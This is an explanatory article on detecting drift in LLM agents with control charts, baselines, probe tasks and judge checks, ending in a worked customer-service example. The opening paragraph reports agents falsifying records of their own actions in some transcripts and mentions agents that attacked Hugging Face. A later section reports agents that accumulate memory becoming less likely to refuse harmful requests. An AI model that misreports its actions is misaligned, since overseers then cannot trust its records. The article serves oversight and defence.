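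Rescoring a fixed set of old transcripts would not reveal this problem, because that checks the judge's consistency and the change is in what the new model writes. Evidence from outside the transcript is more useful. Diario TI reports that, for sensitive work, OpenAI's expanded system compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person. Even the record of an agent's actions may need such a check, since METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated after the July attack.

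## Agents that learn and interact: fixed and moving baselines

An agent with a memory can change its behaviour even if nobody changes the model or the harness, because it uses what it learns in one task in later ones. The operator usually wants this. A shop's support agent that learns new prices in March should give different answers from those it gave in January. If the operator still compares it with its January record, the chart will raise alarms over correct answers.

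### One number for a group of agents

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this problem in groups of agents that learn from one another. Their method turns many written answers into a single series for an ordinary control chart:

1. At every time step, put the same questions to every agent, and repeat each question several times.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the lists from repeated answers.
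3. Use these averages to measure how far each agent at each step is from every other agent, and from itself at other steps.
4. Represent each agent at each step as a point, placed so that the distances between points match the measured ones as closely as possible.
5. Compare the whole set of points at each step with the set at every other step, and use those distances to place the steps along a line. A step's position on the line is its number.

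For example, suppose the group's answers differ by 0.1 between steps 1 and 2, by 0.4 between steps 2 and 3, and by 0.5 between steps 1 and 3. The three steps are then at 0, 0.1 and 0.5. The number measures only how far the group's answers have moved. Neither direction is good or bad, and the number doesn't identify which agent changed.

The control limits lie three standard deviations either side of the mean of a reference window. A fixed window covers an early period, like Phase I in a factory, while a moving window covers the most recent steps. A short window tracks the agent's learning more closely but estimates the limits less reliably. If the values are independent and normally distributed, a 200-step window gives a false alarm on about one step in 320, and a 20-step window on about one in 115.

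### Fixed and moving limits in a simulation

The test used five agents running on GPT-4o mini and 50 questions. Forty questions had fixed answers, and the correct answers to the other ten changed over time, with a 4% chance of a change at each step. Each agent started with the answers to eight fixed and two changing questions, and it received updates only for its own two changing questions. It had to learn everything else by asking the other agents, five questions at a time.

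Helm and colleagues set the fixed limits using steps 100 to 300. After that, the group's number drifted below its old mean and repeatedly crossed the lower limit, although the agents were only learning new answers. With limits based on the previous 200 steps, the number stayed mostly within them.

They also tried agents that never replaced an answer they already had. This group's number soon stopped moving, but its accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than guessing. A chart of its behaviour would have shown an extremely stable process. Tracking accuracy against the current answers would have revealed the problem. It would also have been fairer to the learning group, because a correct update changes the answer without lowering the score.

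A moving baseline can also absorb a slow, harmful change. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every harmful drift. Their proofs cover only their own fixed and moving charts, under assumptions that include independent observations, which they acknowledge their simulations do not satisfy.

The conjecture is plausible for a monitor that has access only to answers, because no rule could separate learning from a harmful change if both produced the same answers. It is less obvious for a monitor that also has access to what each agent wrote to memory, or that has the correct answers. Helm and colleagues expect the same tradeoff in those cases but call it an open question.

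The simulation is also easier than live monitoring. The method calculated every step's position on the line together, so each position depended partly on later data. An operator who wants alarms in real time has to fix the coordinates using a reference period, which makes another part of the method depend on a fixed baseline. Agents that teach one another also produce dependent observations, as did the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

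### Questions that should not change

In an earlier test, Bridgeford and Helm (2025, *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*) used control topics to separate a particular change from general drift. They built 99 agents from the Twitter posts of members of the US Congress. Every agent ran on the same small model, Ministral-8B, and answered each question using the two most relevant posts its politician had made by the date being tested. Only the posts changed over time, so a model update could not have caused any shift.

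The agents answered 100 questions on each of three topics, 25 times per question, at 14 dates from 2018 to 2024. COVID-19 should have affected answers on public health most. Answers on general politics would also reflect ordinary political change, and answers on sweets and chocolate would reflect changes in writing style or software faults.

Bridgeford and Helm ranked the 13 intervals between dates by how much the agents' answers shifted, then checked whether the largest shifts fell near April 2021, the middle of the pandemic's first two years. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and averages 0 if they are unrelated:

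| Topic | Kendall's tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| General politics | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Sweets and chocolate | 0.01 | 0.956 |

The pattern fits an effect of the pandemic, and the four sharpest shifts in the public health answers all fell in those two years. But with 13 intervals and no true relationship, tau would have a standard error of about 0.21, so the gap between public health and politics could easily be due to chance. Politics is also an imperfect control, because the pandemic was itself a political subject.

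Alarms on individual agents are weaker evidence than the pattern over time. The test gave false alarms in 5% to 10% of simulated cases instead of the intended 5%, and Bridgeford and Helm accepted this because correcting it would have quadrupled the computation. At that rate, 99 agents and 13 intervals would produce 64 to 129 false alarms per topic if nothing had changed.

An operator could use control topics in the same way. The shop's agent should change its answers about prices but not its answers about how to treat an abusive customer. If only the price answers change, learning is a likely explanation, but if both change, the operator should suspect the model or the harness.

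### Drift within one conversation

Some drift happens within a single conversation, as the model's own earlier replies pile up in the text it reads. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, measured it with 100-turn dialogues in which the user reports events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asks a question with an exact answer at every turn. Each model either saw the full history or saw only the current turn and a summary of the stock, budget or other state, which a program had checked. There were 30 dialogues per model in each condition:

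| Model | Accuracy with full history, turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Accuracy with checked summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

In dialogues that stayed easy throughout, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% with the summary, so harder questions cannot explain the fall.

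A control chart has no usable baseline here, because the decline begins before there is enough data to set one. Other conversations would not supply a good baseline either if they all decline in the same way, because an accuracy of 10% at turn 50 would then count as normal.

Şenol tested alarm rules on a stable background by using the dialogues with checked summaries. In 18 dialogues per model, the questions changed in difficulty at planned turns, and in 12 they did not. He developed the rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models. One rule was a CUSUM on accuracy over the last 20 turns. The other raised an alarm when coherence fell too low, where coherence means that consecutive steps in the model's reasoning do not contradict each other.

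| Rule | Model | Drifting dialogues detected within 33 turns | Stable dialogues with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence threshold | Llama-3 70B | 11 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Coherence threshold | Gemma 3 12B | 16 of 18 | 3 of 12 |
| CUSUM on accuracy | Llama-3 70B | 6 of 18 | |
| CUSUM on accuracy | Gemma 3 12B | 1 of 18 | |

The coherence rule was more sensitive, but on Llama it signalled in 61% of drifting dialogues and 50% of stable ones, so an alarm was very little evidence of drift. It did better on Gemma, where the rates were 89% and 25%.

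The CUSUM failed partly because of its design. It waited for 20 answers and then skipped the next 20 averages, so it could not signal before turn 40, although the first planned change was often at turn 34. In a later check, Şenol ran a CUSUM on the individual answers, with turns 1 to 30 as the baseline. On Llama, it detected 14 of the 18 drifting dialogues but gave false alarms in three of the 12 stable ones.

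The larger problem is that one conversation contains too little data. If accuracy starts at 80%, it must drop by about 24 points for a single check of the last 20 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Allowing for repeated checks from turn 34 to turn 100 raises the required drop to 38 points. The planned changes were only 10 to 30 points. Pooling the same turns from six dialogues lowers the required drops to 10 points for a single check and 15 for repeated checks. When Şenol pooled his dialogues in sixes, a CUSUM found the change in all three drifting groups for both models. It also gave a false alarm in one of the two stable groups for Gemma, but two groups are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

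An operator usually doesn't know the right answer in a live conversation, and measures that don't need it can be misleading. As GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8% with the full history, the similarity between its repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98 and its coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model with the wrong stock figure can reason from it consistently. In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) propose measuring how much each message helps to predict the next one, which also needs no answer key. They have not tested an alarm threshold, false-alarm rate or detection delay for this measure.

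*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) reports more hopeful results. It compared three models with a reference model, GPT-4.1, over about ten turns. The gap between the three models' token probabilities and GPT-4.1's levelled off, and reminders of the user's goal usually reduced it. These findings are compatible with Şenol's, whose accuracy figures also levelled off, though at only about 10%.

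### What could anchor a moving baseline

An anchor is a comparison that stays the same as the agent changes. Dongre and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as an anchor, but a hosted model may change while keeping the same name. Fixed probe tasks are easier to control. In the simulation by Helm and colleagues, the early accuracy baseline could have been kept for the 40 questions with fixed answers, because correct learning would never lower accuracy on them. Tracking only those questions would not detect harm confined to the other ten.

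An agent with a memory may remember the probe tasks used to test it. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by letting the agent read its memory during a test but not write to it. The answer key is also updated when the facts change, so if a user's budget has changed, the correct answer is the latest budget. Some questions ask about facts that never changed.

Their results show why such probes are useful. One type of memory kept the full record of every session and searched it for relevant passages. With GPT-4o mini, its accuracy on simple facts still fell by 37 points between session 8 and session 50, because the search returned similar entries instead of the right ones. The agent rarely said that it didn't know. It was also less accurate when it had to use a fact in a task, such as writing an email to the user's gym, than when it was asked for the fact directly,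 so probes should resemble real work.

Comparing the agent with a copy of itself can narrow down the cause. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tests agents with their accumulated experience and with it cleared between tasks. If only the agent with its experience gets worse on the same tasks, its memory is the likely cause. If both get worse, the operator should look at the model, the tools and the tasks. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more direct check, which measures how far the memory has moved from a reference ledger of true facts, but someone has to keep that ledger correct.

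Probes of safety behaviour should keep a fixed baseline, because ordinary learning can make an agent less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), after a coding agent accumulated memories, it refused harmful requests 45% less often, and the share of such requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar decline in safety when every stored experience came from a harmless task. Most of the decline happened early, and no model returned to its initial level. An operator who moved the baseline because the agent had done only harmless tasks would have accepted the decline as normal.

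### Re-baselining after a known change

A planned update is a better reason to move the baseline because its date and cause are known, but the operator still has to measure its effect first. At session 30, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained an agent's memory, then compared the result with a paired run that kept the original model. For memories that were repeatedly rewritten, the share of facts still stored at session 50 ranged from 64 points lower than in the paired run to 21 points higher. The share barely changed for memories that kept the original records. An operator who started a new baseline at session 31 without this comparison would have included the later losses in it.

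It therefore makes sense to run the old and new versions on the same probes, decide whether the difference is acceptable, and only then record a new baseline. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift monitor for agents, compares prompts with a set of reference examples and proposes changes to that set when users mark its alerts as right or wrong. As a similar safeguard, it evaluates both the old and new sets before adopting the new one. However, users mark only the alerts they receive, so their feedback cannot reveal drift that the monitor missed.

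The operator should also keep the original baseline. Suppose four approved updates each lower an agent's success rate by two points, so that it falls from 90% to 82%. The operator would need about 3,800 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the first drop at the 5% significance level. Comparing the latest version with the original would take only about 290 runs of each, if the original version is still available or its results came from the same probes.

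## A monitoring scheme for one agent deployment, worked with numbers

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that handles 2,000 tasks a day, such as refunds, late deliveries and changes of address. All figures about the shop and agent are invented. A task fails if the agent doesn't resolve it according to the shop's rules. The shop wants to know when the agent gets worse, without mistaking a week of harder requests or a stricter judge for a worse agent.

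### What to measure

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a baseline of two to four weeks. It advises tracking behaviour, such as which tools an agent chooses and how often it hands a case to a person, as well as speed and errors. The shop takes four weeks and sets up 20 charts:

| Source | Amount per day | Charts |
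|---|---|---|
| Probe tasks | 100 | Failures, tokens, tool calls |
| Random real tasks, scored by a judge | 200 | Failures overall (three charts) and for each of five types of request |
| Logs of all tasks | 2,000 | Share of hard tasks, handovers to staff, refunds paid, tool errors, length of replies |
| Archived transcripts, rescored by the judge | 40 | Good work failed, bad work passed |
| Complaints | About 10 | Rate on the current version, rate on any new version |

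The probe tasks never change. The agent does them in a test copy of the shop's systems, through the same harness that customers use. Ordinary software checks the result, for example by looking for the right refund in the accounts. Changes in the customers or the judge therefore can't affect the probe results. But customers may start asking for things that no probe covers, so the shop also needs the random sample of real tasks.

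Some events need no chart. A refund above the agent's limit should alert someone the first time it happens.

### Adjusting for harder tasks

In the baseline, easy tasks fail 10% of the time and hard ones 50%. Hard tasks make up 10% of traffic, so 14% of all tasks fail. If the share of hard tasks rises to 30%, failures rise to 22% even though the agent hasn't changed. If the share stays at 10% but the odds of failure double on every task, failures rise to 23%. We can't tell these two cases apart from the raw failure rate alone.

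The surgeons' risk-adjusted CUSUM can. For doubled odds, its weights are:

| Task | Failure | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | +0.60 | −0.10 |
| Hard | +0.29 | −0.41 |

An unadjusted CUSUM treats every task as having a 14% chance of failure. The average change in each sum per task, before the floor at zero, is:

| Situation | Failures | Unadjusted CUSUM | Risk-adjusted CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14% | −0.034 | −0.029 |
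| More hard tasks, same agent | 22% | +0.021 | −0.036 |
| Same tasks, doubled odds | 23% | +0.029 | +0.033 |

When hard tasks become more common, the unadjusted sum climbs and would give an alarm in a day or two, while the adjusted sum still drifts down. With a limit of 7.4 and 200 tasks a day, standard approximations give the adjusted chart one false alarm about every 370 days. If the odds double, the chart signals after about 200 tasks, or one day.

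The shop has to use a fixed rule to decide which tasks are hard before the agent starts work. It could count a task as hard if the request involves more than one order or an exception to policy. If the rule drifted and began to label one easy task in ten as hard, the expected failure rate would rise from 14% to 17.6%, which could hide a real increase in failures of 3.6 percentage points.

Each type of request has its own chart because an overall chart can miss a fault that affects only one type. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in one topic, while separate monitors did. Suppose a fault doubles the odds of failure only for refunds, which are a fifth of the shop's tasks. The overall chart would take more than a month on average to signal, while the refund chart would take about four days, even though it receives only 40 tasks a day.

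### Checking the judge as a factory checks a gauge

The example so far assumes a perfect judge. Factories test their measuring instruments with a gauge study, in which several operators measure the same parts several times. JMP divides the resulting measurement variation into repeatability, the variation when one operator remeasures the same part, and reproducibility, the variation between operators. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, apply the same idea to panels of language-model judges. In a gauge study for the shop, the parts would be transcripts, and the operators would be the judge, any replacement judge and human graders.

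Model judges are often inconsistent when they score the same item again. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight models each score the same items three times with the same settings. They measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly want at least 0.8. Alpha was 0.33 to 0.79 when the judges labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source, and 0.27 to 0.56 when they chose the better of two conversations. Even the best judge gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of the conversations.

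Newer measurements show that a judge's consistency depends on the form of the question. For *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent a judge 100 identical requests on two days, asking it each time to rank ten answers. It returned the same full ranking 78 times but the same top choice 95 times. In a follow-up, agreement was about 80% whether the repeats came on the same day or on different days, so the variation was not drift. The shop therefore asks its judge only whether a task passed or failed. It also has the judge score some transcripts three times because, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out, a single score per item can't measure the judge's own noise.

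With 600 judge calls a day, the shop would learn more from scoring 600 tasks once than from scoring 200 tasks three times and taking the majority vote, because voting adds little accuracy. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that the majority of three runs was only one to three percentage points more accurate than a single run. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), five votes from a small judge raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it usually repeated its own mistakes.

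Agreement between graders also doesn't show that their grades are right. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three trained examiners with three models on 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The models agreed with each other more than the examiners did, with an alpha of 0.77 against 0.36. But the examiners disagreed partly because the grading rules allowed two readings, and the models had converged on the more popular one. If the shop's staff disagree about a transcript, the shop should first check whether its policy is clear.

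The staff label 400 archived transcripts, 300 as good and 100 as failures. The judge wrongly fails 15 of the good ones (5%) and catches 85 of the failures. In live use, it will therefore record failures on 13% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones, or 16.2% overall. The chart should use these recorded rates as its baseline, since otherwise the judge's ordinary mistakes would look like drift. The mistakes still make real changes harder to detect. With the limit reset to keep the same false-alarm rate, the chart needs about 350 tasks instead of 200 to detect a doubling in the odds of failure.

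### When the judge changes

Suppose the judge becomes stricter and wrongly fails 12% of good work instead of 5%. Recorded failures rise from 16.2% to 22.2%. If the agent's odds of failure doubled instead, recorded failures would rise to 23.4%. The chart can't reliably distinguish these cases either, but rerunning the judge on archived transcripts can, because changes in the agent don't affect them.

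Li's scheme continuously rescores such an archive and attributes the change to the judge if the archive's alarm comes before the main alarm or soon after it. This works only if the archive's alarm is fast enough. In one test, Li changed only the judge. The scheme wrongly attributed the change to the monitored system in 48 of 60 runs when the archive held 50 items and the judge rescored one for every 20 new items. It never made this error with 200 archived items and one rescored for every five new ones.

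The shop also rescores one archived transcript for every five new ones, but this would take about four days to detect the stricter judge, while the main chart would signal after nearly three. The shop can find out sooner whether the judge has changed by rescoring the whole archive as soon as the main chart signals, which takes only 400 calls. The stricter judge would fail about 36 of the 300 good transcripts instead of 15. If 26 verdicts had changed from pass to fail and five from fail to pass, the paired z-score would be 21/√31, or about 3.8.

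A planned judge upgrade needs the same check beforehand. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of several judges on fixed research proposals. Newer versions were not consistently stricter. One gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different explanation for each. They propose three checks, in this order:

1. If the new judge gives most items the same score or barely separates good from bad, don't use it.
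2. If it changes the ranking of items by more than ordinary noise, keep the old judge or rescore the old items.
3. If only the general level has moved, convert the old scores to the new scale.

The third remedy can be incomplete. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the new judge was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 test items and 0.73 on a larger pool. In the pool, the two versions put 33% of the items on different sides of the cut-off, and conversion reduced this only to 19%. The shop has kept its 5,600 baseline transcripts, so it can rescore them all with the new judge and calculate new expected rates directly.

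### How many false alarms to accept

If the 20 charts are independent and each gives one false alarm every 370 days on average, the shop will have one about every 18 days. Charts that share data are not independent, so some false alarms will come in groups, but the average number of chart signals stays the same.

The shop can tolerate this many false alarms if the first response is only to rescore the archive and repeat the probes. If each alarm meant waking an engineer, the shop might accept only one false alarm every 90 days. Each chart would then need a run length of 1,800 days. For the main CUSUM, this raises the average delay in detecting doubled odds from about 350 tasks to 450, or half a day. The increase is small because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length.

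A dashboard that repeats an ordinary significance test has no such budget for false alarms. Li re-ran a 5% test on recent scores each time a new score arrived, and the test gave a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

### Complaints and the change log

The shop releases each new version to a random 10% of customers first and doesn't tell them which version they have. Complaints normally follow 0.5% of tasks, so the new version's 1,400 tasks in the first week should produce about seven complaints. If they produce 12, that is weak evidence of a fault, because chance alone would produce at least that many in about one week in 19.

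The content of the complaints is more informative. If users report in five of the new version's 12 complaints that the agent asked for the order number twice, compared with three of the old version's 63, the share is nearly nine times as high. As with drug reports, this ratio doesn't measure the risk, but the engineers can use it to choose which sessions to replay on both versions.

The change log records every change to the model, system prompt, tools, settings, shop policies, judge and difficulty rule. After an alarm, the engineer looks for changes near the time when the CUSUM was last at zero. If the log is busy, it will often show a change near that time by chance. For example, if the shop changes something on three days in ten, a random three-day period has a 66% chance of including a change. A match is therefore a reason to test the change, but it doesn't establish that the change caused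 the decline.

### What to do after an alarm

AWS recommends automated investigation for performance problems, human review for changes in behaviour, and immediate escalation for security problems. The shop's plan is more specific:

| Signal | Who checks what first | Action if the check confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| More judged failures | Engineer rescores the archive and repeats the probes | Find the change that caused it and roll it back |
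| Changed verdicts on the archive | Owner of the judge checks its version and prompt | Restore the old judge or rescore the baseline |
| More probe failures, normal real tasks | Engineer checks the test system | Repair the test, or look for a fault the sample missed |
| More hard tasks | Support manager reads recent requests | Send more of them to staff |
| More complaints about a new version | Support manager reads them, engineer replays sessions | Stop the release |
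| Refund above the limit | Person on duty reads the session at once | Turn off the refund tool |

During a staged release, rollback can be automatic. The judge scores 200 tasks a day from each version for five days. The shop rolls back the new version if it is worse by more than 2.4 standard errors at any daily check, a threshold that accounts for checking five times. If the new version doubles the odds of failure, the expected difference is 1.8 standard errors after one day, 2.6 after two and 3.2 after three, so it will usually be rolled back on the second or third day. A change in task difficulty or in the judge normally affects both versions, so it is unlikely to trigger a rollback. A mistaken rollback only delays the release. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) describes a similar automatic rule for an agent that forecasts retail sales.

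Once every customer has the new version, an engineer should decide whether to roll back, because there is no longer a comparison group and the previous version may lack a needed policy update. The engineer rolls back if the archive shows that the judge is unchanged and the previous version does better on the probes. If the agent is causing serious harm, it makes sense to roll back or turn off the affected tool first and run the tests afterwards.

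AWS also recommends a rolling baseline, updated weekly for agents that change often. On the main failure chart, that could hide a slow rise in failures. If the odds of failure rise by 1% a day, the failure rate rises by only about 0.7 percentage points in a week, roughly half the standard error of the difference between two weeks' samples. The shop therefore resets this baseline only after it has explained and accepted a change, and it keeps the original baseline.

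### Three changes worked through on paper

The estimates below assume 370-day run lengths and the imperfect judge:

| | Sudden harness fault | Slow decline | More hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged real tasks, risk-adjusted | About two days | About a month | No signal expected |
| Probe tasks | Second daily run | About a month | No signal expected |
| Share of hard tasks | No signal expected | No signal expected | First day |
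| Complaints | Three days or more | More than a month | Three days or more |

In the first case, an urgent update skips the staged release and goes to every customer. The update cuts off long order histories, which doubles the odds of failure. This causes about 180 extra failures a day, compared with 18 if only a tenth of customers had received it. The chart of tool calls may signal on the first day if the agent keeps repeating its searches. After the main alarm, the archive gives its usual results, the log shows the update, and the previous version passes more probes than the new one, so the engineer rolls back the update.

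In the second case, the agent's memory fills with outdated policies and the odds of failure rise by 1% a day. The true failure rate reaches about 18% before the main chart signals, and by then the decline has caused more than a thousand extra failures, more than the sudden fault would cause in five days. A second chart, tuned to a 25% rise in the odds, would signal roughly a week earlier. The probes detect this decline only if the agent can read its live memory while doing them. No single change in the log explains the decline, and going back to an older harness would leave the memory as it was. The engineer runs the probes with and without the memory, finds the cause and removes the outdated entries.

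In the third case, a courier strike raises the share of hard tasks from 10% to 30%. The logs contain about 600 hard tasks on the first day instead of the usual 200, which ordinarily varies by about 13 either way. Neither the adjusted chart nor the probes signal a problem, so there is no reason to roll anything back. But customers still experience about 160 extra failures a day, so the support manager moves staff to the hard requests.

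The adjustment works only if the new hard tasks are as hard as the old ones. If the agent fails on two-thirds of the strike-related requests instead of half, their odds of failure are double what the adjustment assumes, and the chart for delivery requests will rise even though the agent hasn't changed. The engineer would find that the probe results are normal and the judge hasn't changed, and would then have to read the transcripts to learn that the difficulty rule needs a third category.
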